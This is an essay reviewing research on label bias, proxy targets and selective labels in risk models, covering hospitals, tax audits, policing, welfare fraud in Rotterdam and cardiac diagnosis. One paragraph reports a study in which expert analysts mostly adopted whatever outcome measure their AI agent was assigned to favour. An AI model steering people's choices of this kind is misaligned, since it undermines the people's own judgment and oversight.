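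A model trained to predict cost can still rank patients correctly by need if its features don't reveal their group. Suppose the hospital examined every patient thoroughly and used only the results as features, without race or past costs. Two patients, one from each group, who each needed $10,000 of care would now get the same score. If the groups were equally large at that level of need, the score would be 9,000, halfway between the $10,000 that the group A patient will cost and the $8,000 that the group B patient will cost. The ranking would be right even though cost was the wrong label. But an auditor who checked calibration for cost would find that group A cost more than its scores predicted and group B cost less. If the developer fixed this by adding race as a feature, the scores would become 10,000 and 8,000. The model would then pass the audit, but it would again score group B patients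 lower than group A patients with the same need.

The smaller health model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained, which left out race and past costs and enrolled more of the sickest patients, was a step towards this exception. Reaching it fully is hard because other features often reveal a person's group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured how strongly other features reveal group in several datasets. In the Adult dataset, a simple model could identify gender with an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Biased labels led to the most unfairness in datasets with strong proxies for group.

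Whether to use race in risk prediction is disputed in medicine, where leading institutions have recommended leaving it out. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts objections to this recommendation from the economist Charles Manski and colleagues, and reports scant evidence on whether using race worsens health inequities. The algebra suggests that whether to use race depends on the label. Race may add useful information about risk when the label is sound, but if the label is cost, it also adds information about who gets less care.

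### How a vague aim becomes a label

Few organisations choose the wrong target on purpose. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how the outcome to be predicted gets chosen in practice. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, CarCorp (a pseudonym), collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

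Staff disagreed about what made a lead high quality, but settled on whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval processes, so the goal became to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it. The company had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10 per cent of leads and only as ranges. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, and the task became predicting who scored above 500. The models did little better than chance for people near that line, and the company eventually halted the project.

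Each step was a reasonable response to a practical obstacle, and the staff rarely discussed ethics explicitly. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling apart different kinds of bad credit, a task the manager had not asked for. If the model had worked, its accuracy figures would have measured how well it predicted a credit score above 500. Passi and Barocas point out that developers usually test a model on data labelled the same way as the training data, so the tests do not reveal errors in the labels.

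Governments make similar substitutions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a British system for detecting benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Investigations later found that the system's errors differed systematically by characteristics including age and disability. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions two more cases, graduation as a stand-in for academic success and readmission as a stand-in for the quality of hospital care.

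AI models now make some of these choices. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. They tested how the models handled outcomes altered by earlier decisions, such as a patient who looks low-risk because treatment worked, rather than proxy labels. Without a hint, the six older models never handled such outcomes correctly in the child welfare and health care tasks, while the five newer ones did so in 23 and 2 per cent of responses respectively. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of responses were right. The models could evidently write the code but often didn't choose the right problem unprompted.

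A model's choice of outcome measure matters more if people accept it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

The choice of label can create a disparity even when the label is accurate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against records of self-reported race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

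Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS audited about 3 per cent of Black claimants and 1 per cent of other claimants. It selects most of these audits automatically and without using race. Its main programme looks for overclaims of refundable credits, which the government pays out even if they exceed the tax a person owes. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income, and the IRS could have looked for the total amount underpaid from any source.

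To compare the two objectives, Elzayn and colleagues needed audit results for returns the IRS had not picked out as suspicious. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS carries out for research. Among the claimants in this sample, they simulated auditing the 1.45 per cent with the largest errors of one kind, and separately the 1.45 per cent with the largest errors of the other. They ran each simulation once with the amounts the audits had found and once with amounts a model predicted from information available before the audit.

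| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underpayment, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the outcome being predicted reverses the disparity. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the rules (27 per cent against 16 per cent), and this mistake leads to large reductions in credits. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, since marriage rates are lower among Black Americans and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. But the amount of credit anyone can overclaim is limited. The largest underpayments come from people with substantial business income who report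 so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

This case differs from the 80-cent example. The random audits measure overclaimed credits reasonably well for both groups, and the IRS would still audit Black claimants more often even if it predicted those overclaims perfectly. The disparity comes largely from a decision about which errors to pursue. Someone with the IRS's data can calculate the effects of each objective, but not whether a dollar of overclaimed credit deserves more attention than a dollar of hidden income.

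The IRS has a practical reason for its choice. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs it about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching objectives would raise total costs nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. The extra underpayment detected would considerably exceed the extra cost, but the agency would probably have to audit fewer people in the short term.

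The objective accounts for only part of the gap. Selecting on actual overclaims would produce a difference of 1.08 percentage points between the groups, compared with the existing 1.96. Errors in prediction seem to explain part of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's name is missing for 54 per cent of the children that Black claimants list, compared with 37 per cent for other claimants. This makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to his claim. Elzayn and colleagues also compared models that predict the amount of an error with models that predict the chance of an error above $100. This choice widened the disparity under one objective and narrowed it under the other, so it does not explain what the IRS does.

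### Knee pain and whose measurement counts

In the tax study, the researchers could observe both candidate labels. Doctors who treat knee arthritis have a harder problem, because their two measures of severity, reported pain and X-ray grades, give different results. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Stress or other circumstances outside the knee may make the pain worse. The radiologists' grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, may also miss physical damage.

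Researchers, two of whom had worked on the health-risk study, tested these explanations by changing the label. They had X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 patients in the United States. They trained a neural network on 25,049 images to predict, from the image alone, the pain that patients reported in each knee, and tested it on another 1,295 patients. If the network could predict more of the racial difference in pain than the radiologists' grades did, some of the cause was probably visible in the knee.

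Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9 per cent of the original difference. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, a reduction of 43 per cent. The network's scores also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, which suggests that the network was not simply detecting race from the X-rays.

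This is good evidence that the standard grades miss something, but the network explains only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10 per cent for the grades, and nobody knows which features of the image it uses. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remains unexplained. Even so, the network's score could substantially change who is offered surgery. In a simulation that used severe pain and a severe X-ray to identify candidates for knee replacement, using the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11 to 22 per cent. The study could not test whether those patients would do better after surgery.

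A technical audit of a model trained on the radiologists' grades would have used those same grades as the correct answers, so it could have found the model accurate for every group without revealing the problem. The researchers found it because they took patients' reports of pain seriously, when the usual interpretation was that the pain had causes outside the knee.

### Arrests as a record of crime

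There is no equivalent of the X-ray for measuring crime. Many researchers have tested risk tools on arrests for violent crimes to limit the problem with arrest data that Chouldechova raised over COMPAS, because police have less discretion in these cases and the records might be less biased. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which Chouldechova co-wrote, examined this assumption.

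One study used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records include incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police arrested the offender. The rate was 56 per cent for White offenders and 42 per cent for Black offenders. The difference was largest for robbery (36 per cent for White offenders and 19 per cent for Black offenders) and aggravated assault (62 and 44 per cent), and small for murder and rape.

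Much of the reason Black offenders in Tennessee were arrested less often than White offenders is geography. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police in each city arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5 per cent of those with a White offender.

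Arrest rates play the same role here as spending rates in the hospital example. Suppose a score is calibrated for simple-assault arrests in both cities. Because an assault in Memphis is half as likely to end in an arrest, people there would have committed about twice as many assaults as people in Nashville with the same score. A tool for the whole state would therefore tend to understate the risk from Memphis defendants, most of whom are Black. But for drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A label like "any new arrest within two years" mixes both kinds of offence, so even the direction of its overall bias is uncertain.

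The records also don't show what causes the differences. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. Agencies may also record incidents differently, and if some leave out incidents without an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a statistical model, but the estimate changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. They conclude that these data alone are not enough to correct a risk tool. The data also include only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

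This is a serious problem for the diagnosis version of the separability claim. The best available check on arrests here is another police record, whereas the hospital's researchers could at least compare bills with blood tests.

### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the target, the outcome of real interest. Their main example is differences in policing. Developers generally assume that an extra feature can only help, since a model can give little weight to a useless one, but that reasoning holds for predicting the label, the recorded outcome used to train the model, and can fail for the target.

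Suppose two people have two past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a neighbourhood where a fifth do. Their records imply about four past offences for the first person and ten for the second. If where people live has no effect on how they behave, and everyone's offending moves halfway back towards an average of six, the first person will commit five offences in the next period and the second eight. But the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second 1.6.

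A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If the developer adds neighbourhood as an input, the model predicts arrests more accurately and ranks the two people in the wrong order.

The general rule compares two correlations. Let Y be the target, Y′ the proxy label, X the features already in the model and Z the one under consideration. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives predictions of the target that are at least as good whenever

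$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X).$$

The developer should drop a feature if, among people whose other recorded features are the same, it is associated with a higher label but a lower target, or the reverse. If the label differs from the target only by random error unrelated to the features, the usual advice to add more features is right.

A developer can calculate how a feature correlates with the label, but usually not how it correlates with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this problem using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if people arrested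 in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from the county's records which assumption is true, so the choice of features depends on knowledge about policing and crime.

Dropping features may also reduce a disparity by reducing prediction errors that affect one group more. Elzayn and colleagues removed six features whose distributions differed markedly by race from their model of overclaimed credits. The model performed about as well at the existing audit rate, and the disparity fell substantially. Both models predicted the same label, so the original model's errors had presumably affected Black claimants more.

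Adding people from a disadvantaged group to the training data can similarly backfire when their labels reflect how badly an institution treated them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* finds that even fairly weak label bias can make it better to leave the group out of the training data entirely. In the knee study, however, more diverse training data helped. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial pain gap as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times. The two findings are compatible if patients' reports of pain are a reasonably good label, because more examples from a group help when their labels are sound.

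Coston proposes a statistical test that developers can use to detect a bad label before using it, and that needs only recorded data. It checks whether a model predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. In an admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, but Coston argues that it should prompt developers to reconsider what they are predicting. The test would probably have caught some crude cases, such as a hiring model that mostly identifies men. It is less likely to catch the hospital's problem, because a cost score can pass by predicting cost much better than it predicts race, while the patients in one group are still 25 per cent needier at every score.

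## How past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded

Institutions often have no recorded outcome for most people, because they learn the outcome only for those they decide to check. Police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband by searching him, and a bank sees whether someone repays a loan only if it has lent her the money. Researchers call this selective labels. It differs from label bias, which distorts an outcome that has been recorded for everyone.

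An official decides whom to check, relying partly on facts recorded in the file and partly on unrecorded impressions, such as how nervous someone looks. Only the people checked have a recorded outcome. A developer trains a model on those people, and the institution then uses it to score everyone, including the kinds of people that officials rarely checked. Elzayn and colleagues could avoid relying on officials' choices in their tax study because the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Police don't search people at random, so they have no comparable data.

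### Two groups searched at different thresholds

Suppose officers see 1,000 pedestrians from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 100 people in each group are carrying contraband. In each group, 100 people look very nervous, and 50 of them are carrying contraband. Another 200 look slightly nervous, and 40 of them are carrying it. The other 700 don't look nervous, and 10 of them are carrying it. Officers search people in group A only if they look very nervous, but they search anyone in group B who looks nervous at all. They don't record how nervous anyone looked.

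| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People carrying contraband | 100 | 100 |
| People searched | 100 | 300 |
| People found with contraband | 50 | 90 |
| Hit rate (finds per search) | 50% | 30% |
| Finds per person seen | 5% | 9% |

The two groups behave identically but look different in the records. Officers search 200 slightly nervous people in group B whom they would have let pass in group A. These people are less often carrying anything than the others searched, which lowers group B's hit rate. Both hit rates are far above the true rate of 10 per cent because officers pick out suspicious people in both groups.

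An analyst with only the search records could not tell what had happened, because the same hit rates could arise if officers treated the groups alike and the people they searched in group A carried contraband more often.

### When biased searches produce a lenient model

A model trained on the people searched can reverse the officers' bias against group B instead of repeating it. If the model's only feature is a person's group, it will give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.3. Police who relied on the scores would then concentrate on group A, which their officers had treated more leniently. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this can happen quite generally, and call it bias reversal.

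In their model, Y is 1 if a person is carrying contraband, X is what the officer records, U is what the officer notices but doesn't record, and R is 1 for members of the group that officers are biased against. An officer searches someone if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c - \tau R.$$

The left-hand side is the officer's estimate of the chance of finding something, c is the cost of a search, and τ measures bias. When τ is larger, officers search members of the disadvantaged group, B, on weaker suspicion. They therefore search more people in group B who look less suspicious, and the average risk among those searched in the group falls. A model trained on the searches then predicts a lower risk for group B, while its predictions for the other group stay the same. If officers were biased enough to search everyone in group B, the hit rate would be 10 per cent, which is the group's true rate.

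The result also holds when discrimination produces too few labels instead of too many. Suppose a manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants than for white ones. Few Black applicants get jobs, but those who do are unusually strong in ways their files don't show. A model trained on employees' performance will then rate Black applicants more highly than it would have if the manager had been fair.

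Everything depends on what the developer asks the model to predict. The same 400 searches can produce three different models:

| Outcome predicted | People in the training data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | Those searched | 50% | 30% |
| Being searched | Everyone seen | 10% | 30% |
| Being searched and found with contraband | Everyone seen | 5% | 9% |

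Rambachan and Roth also prove that a model trained to predict the officers' decisions inherits their bias, as does one trained on data that count everyone they didn't search as innocent. They note that developers of hiring tools commonly train on past human decisions, and that some medical applications count untested patients as healthy. A developer could therefore turn a model that favours group B into one that penalises it just by filling in the missing outcomes with zeros, which might look like routine data cleaning.

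Rambachan and Roth also tried this on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped pedestrians and sometimes searched them. To imitate officers with different degrees of bias, they treated some of the searches made between 2008 and 2013 as if they had never happened. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained to predict contraband among those still counted as searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two outcomes placed more there.

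This is a strong counterexample to the idea that biased data must produce a biased model, but it shows only that more bias in the searches makes the model more favourable to the group concerned. It does not show that the model is fair at any given level of bias, and the scores of 0.5 and 0.3 are still wrong for both groups. The proof also depends on there being no label bias, meaning that officers record the results honestly, without planting evidence or ignoring it. It allows for random errors in officers' judgement, but may not hold if they rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. If the developer leaves race out of the features, more bias in the searches can make the model more or less favourable to the group, unless the other features reveal race well.

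To predict which group a model will favour, one therefore has to know at which stage officials were biased and how the developer dealt with the people they passed over. It isn't enough to know that the police discriminated.

### People the police never stopped

Researchers also use police records to measure how officers behave, and selection can mislead them in the same way. The New York database includes only people whom officers stopped, not those they looked at but did not stop.

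*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which officers stop white people only if they see them commit a serious crime, such as an assault, but stop other people whatever they are doing. The officers would use force in a larger share of their stops of white people, because more of those stops would involve someone violent. A researcher who compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that the police were biased against white people.

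Adding more control variables doesn't solve this problem, because the two sets of stops contain different kinds of encounter. Some stops of Black and Hispanic people would have happened whatever the person's race. Others happened only because of race, and police would not have stopped those people, or used force against them, if they had been white.

Suppose officers use force in 25 of every 100 stops of minority civilians and 20 of every 100 stops of white civilians. The usual comparison puts the excess at 5. But if 32 of the 100 minority stops happened only because of race, then only 68 would have taken place had the people been white. At the white rate, those 68 stops would have led to force about 13.6 times, so the excess is 11.4, more than double the usual estimate. Knox and colleagues write the correction as

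$$\text{excess} = \text{observed difference} + \rho \times \text{white rate of force},$$

where ρ is the share of minority stops that were discriminatory.

They applied this to about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in 2019. The records include 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic people. By the usual method, about 10 per cent of these would not have happened if the person had been white. After the correction, the figure was 39 per cent. The estimated number of people handcuffed because of their race rose from about 10,000 to 56,000.

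The size of the correction depends on ρ, which the stop records alone barely narrow down, because any value from zero to just below one could have produced the same data. Knox and colleagues therefore took its value from other research. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) compared stops with earlier arrests in each racial group, which implied that 32 per cent of stops of Black people were discriminatory. That figure may be too low, because police discrimination may also have inflated the number of arrests.

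Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) found that 3.8 per cent of white suspects and 2.5 per cent of Black suspects had what officers were looking for. If the stops that would have happened anyway succeeded equally often for both races, extra stops of Black people must have lowered their average. Those extra stops would make up 34 per cent of all stops of Black people if none succeeded, and more if some did.

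The agreement between 32 and 34 per cent is encouraging, although both figures come from police records and neither is a direct observation. The correction also assumes that officers report every use of force, and that they never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if he were Black or Hispanic. It assumes that force is at least as common in stops that would have happened regardless of the person's race as in discriminatory ones. The hardest assumption to defend is that officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable circumstances, once the researcher has adjusted for what the records contain. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption without data on people who were not stopped, but they point out that earlier studies relied on it too.

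Two published corrections do not change the overall result. The *Erratum* (2020) corrects the minimum estimate of how often officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall because of their race from 26 to 22 cases per 1,000 stops, compared with 2.4 under the usual method. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that the table of estimates for Black civilians used 0.35 for ρ, not 0.32 as the article said, which slightly changes the estimates.

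Better data would remove much of the uncertainty. Knox and colleagues propose taking a random sample of cars that pass highway speed cameras and matching their number plates to police records. Researchers would then know how many drivers of each race the police could have stopped and how many they did stop. They could also see most of what an officer sees before deciding whether to stop a car, such as its speed and condition.

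### The Rotterdam welfare model

People came to be included in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud data in several ways. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules. Each year, officials selected the highest-scoring recipients for investigation, 1,000 on average. Some had to provide bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

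Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the materials to reconstruct the model. The city handed over the source code, the list of 315 input variables and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file behind the charts contained the individual records, without names or addresses. The records also lacked the labels showing whom investigators had found to be breaking the rules.

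The training data covered people Rotterdam had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A "yes" included accidental as well as deliberate breaches, much as the British benefit system had counted honest mistakes as fraud. The city had chosen some of these people at random and investigated others after anonymous tips or in "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients.

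The mixture also left some groups almost unrepresented. People under 27 made up about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had 52. Yet age was by far the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. The city was therefore investigating young people based on a pattern drawn from very few cases.

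Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. One compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. The other measured the effect of a single characteristic. Both counted anyone with a score in the top tenth as flagged. To test gender, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as otherwise identical men. When the journalists changed all the variables measuring Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

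Parents were overrepresented among flagged people by a factor of about 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. People with financial problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them. The effects of different characteristics also added up. When the journalists gave everyone in the dataset the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

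These tests are good evidence of what raised a person's score, but they can't show whether the higher scores were mistaken. To check that, the journalists would have needed the labels, preferably for people investigated at random, but they didn't have them and couldn't tell which cases came from the random sample.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the training data were biased. This seems very likely, but the direction of the bias is harder to establish. The model learned only from people the city had investigated, so Rambachan and Roth's reversal could apply. A sweep of a whole neighbourhood that found few violations would make the young men there look less likely to break the rules than other recipients. Anonymous tips might have the opposite effect. In the journalists' example, women come to investigators' attention mainly through tips. If tips uncover more fraud than sweeps do, the model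 will associate being a woman with fraud, even if women and men break the rules equally often. Finding out what happened in Rotterdam would require knowing how each person came to be investigated.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the system in 2021. It also confirmed that the training data included people whom the risk model had selected. Because the city retrained the model every year, each version could influence whose outcomes were used to train the next.

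### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop. In its simplest case, one officer patrols two areas, visiting one each day. The officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, it goes on the record and makes another visit to the same area more likely. The officer records nothing that day in the other area.

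They represent this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should eventually divide the days equally, but the split generally depends on the starting record and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 90 per cent of the time in either area. The records would then show nine times as much crime there as in the other area, and no one could detect the mistake from the records alone.

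Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time, and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. Ensign and colleagues want each area to get patrols in proportion to its crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent of them. On average, though, new records follow the rule

$$\frac{\text{new records in B}}{\text{new records in A}} = \frac{\text{visits to B}}{\text{visits to A}} \times \frac{0.11}{0.10}.$$

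If the officer starts by dividing the days equally, B produces 52.4 per cent of new records, which is the correct share. But once B gets 52.4 per cent of visits, it produces 54.8 per cent of new records, and the officer visits it more often still. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of visits, so its share of visits keeps growing towards 100 per cent. In the long run this happens whatever the starting record was, although a history of heavy policing in A could delay it.

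This is consistent with the reversal that Rambachan and Roth found. The patrol system counts crimes per area and treats an area without a patrol as having none. It therefore resembles the model that treats everyone the police didn't search as innocent, which inherits the bias in their searches. A system that used crimes found per visit would correctly estimate the rates of 10 and 11 per cent, as long as officers kept visiting both areas.

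Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. In the same example, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, B ends up with about 53.6 per cent of patrols, slightly more than it should. The error grows as the areas' crime rates diverge or as the system relies more on what officers find.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with figures from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had compiled in 2016. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and an area chosen at random had 7. Estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The first area therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the second, but about 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Based on estimated drug use, it should have received 61 per cent of the patrols sent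 to the two areas. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, the first area received all the patrols.

A simple way to break the loop is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how much officers patrol each area. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A and the rest in B, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If crime is equally common in both areas, each then adds equally to the record. In the urn simulations, this brought patrols back to the correct shares. It also worked fairly well on a version of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities used, although the predictions remained noisy. The correction changes only the program's input data, so a police force could use it without knowing how the program works, but it would need a record of its patrols.

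The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate in each area. The wide gap in arrest rates between Memphis and Nashville is a reason not to assume this. Ensign and colleagues say that without this assumption the feedback problem remains, but their correction may not work. Their paper is good evidence that the loop can occur even when officers record crime perfectly, but it doesn't measure how much the loop has affected any real police force.

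### Heart attacks in patients nobody tested

In medicine, selective testing can make a model rank patients in the wrong order, which is worse than exaggerating a risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this only for patients they are worried about.

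Some forms of the condition clearly change an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can leave it looking normal. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and test only 50, whose symptoms are severe. They find the disease in 25 (50 per cent). Among 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, they test 500 and find the disease in 150 (30 per cent). A model trained on the tested patients, with only their ECGs as input, will predict a higher risk for normal ECGs. That prediction is correct for the tested patients, but it would be badly wrong for patients with normal ECGs and no alarming symptoms.

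Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients at an American hospital who had undergone the invasive test, to predict which of them would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models did reasonably well among tested patients, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then scored about 66,000 emergency visits by patients who had had neither this test nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients the models rated as riskier were less likely to have such an event.

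The change of outcome could explain part of that fall, since a cardiac event is not the same as a missed diagnosis, but a second experiment suggests that it isn't the main explanation. The researchers trained models for different forms of the disease on records from Chongqing, China, where every patient had undergone the invasive test. They then applied the models to the same untested American patients.

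| Condition the model was trained to predict | AUC for cardiac events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

An ECG can evidently help predict cardiac events in these patients if the model is trained on a suitable label. Among the tenth of patients whom the unstable angina model rated safest, 34.3 per cent had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 per cent of those it rated riskiest. The explanation accounts less well for the NSTEMI result, because this kind of heart attack can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the NSTEMI model still worked.

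Unlike the cost label in the health-risk study, these labels could all be correct, since doctors may have diagnosed every tested patient accurately. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that the order could reverse even if a model estimated risk perfectly among tested patients, as long as doctors tested selectively and some cases could not be detected from the model's inputs. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the rest did not help when the weights used only those inputs, but it worked when they also reflected the hidden information behind the doctors' decisions. In a real hospital, a developer would have to find out why doctors ordered each test, and might need to record symptoms or blood results that the ECG file leaves out.

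### Limiting the possible error

A developer who can't collect outcomes for everyone may still be able to put a limit on how badly a model will perform. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, offer a method for a hospital that has full records of its own patients but only limited statistics about the wider population. It produces an upper bound on the model's average error in that population:

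$$R_Q \le \mathbb{E}_P\left[\,w \cdot \phi \cdot \ell\,\right].$$

R_Q is the average error in the whole population, and the right-hand side is an average over the hospital's patients, P. ℓ is the size of the model's error for each patient. The weight w corrects for differences that the developer can observe. If people over 65 are twice as common in the population as among the patients, each patient over 65 counts double.

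The factor φ accounts for other characteristics that affect who becomes a patient, such as disability, when the developer doesn't know how they combine with the rest in the population. If a particular combination of features and outcome is three times as common among disabled patients as among all patients of the same age and income, φ is 3. Because the calculation assumes the worst case for each patient, it should overstate the true error.

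The developer needs complete population data for at least one characteristic that affects selection, and averages and variances for the other candidate characteristics. A search procedure then identifies the ones that seem to matter. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health research programme, by simulating selection into a hospital's records. The bound held in 97 per cent of tests, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing method they tested. It was seldom too high to be useful.

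They then treated MIMIC-IV, a dataset of emergency patients from one American hospital, as the selected group and All of Us as the population. They could check the bound for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and in both cases it was close to the observed error. This test is more realistic, although the All of Us participants are volunteers and so are also a selected group.

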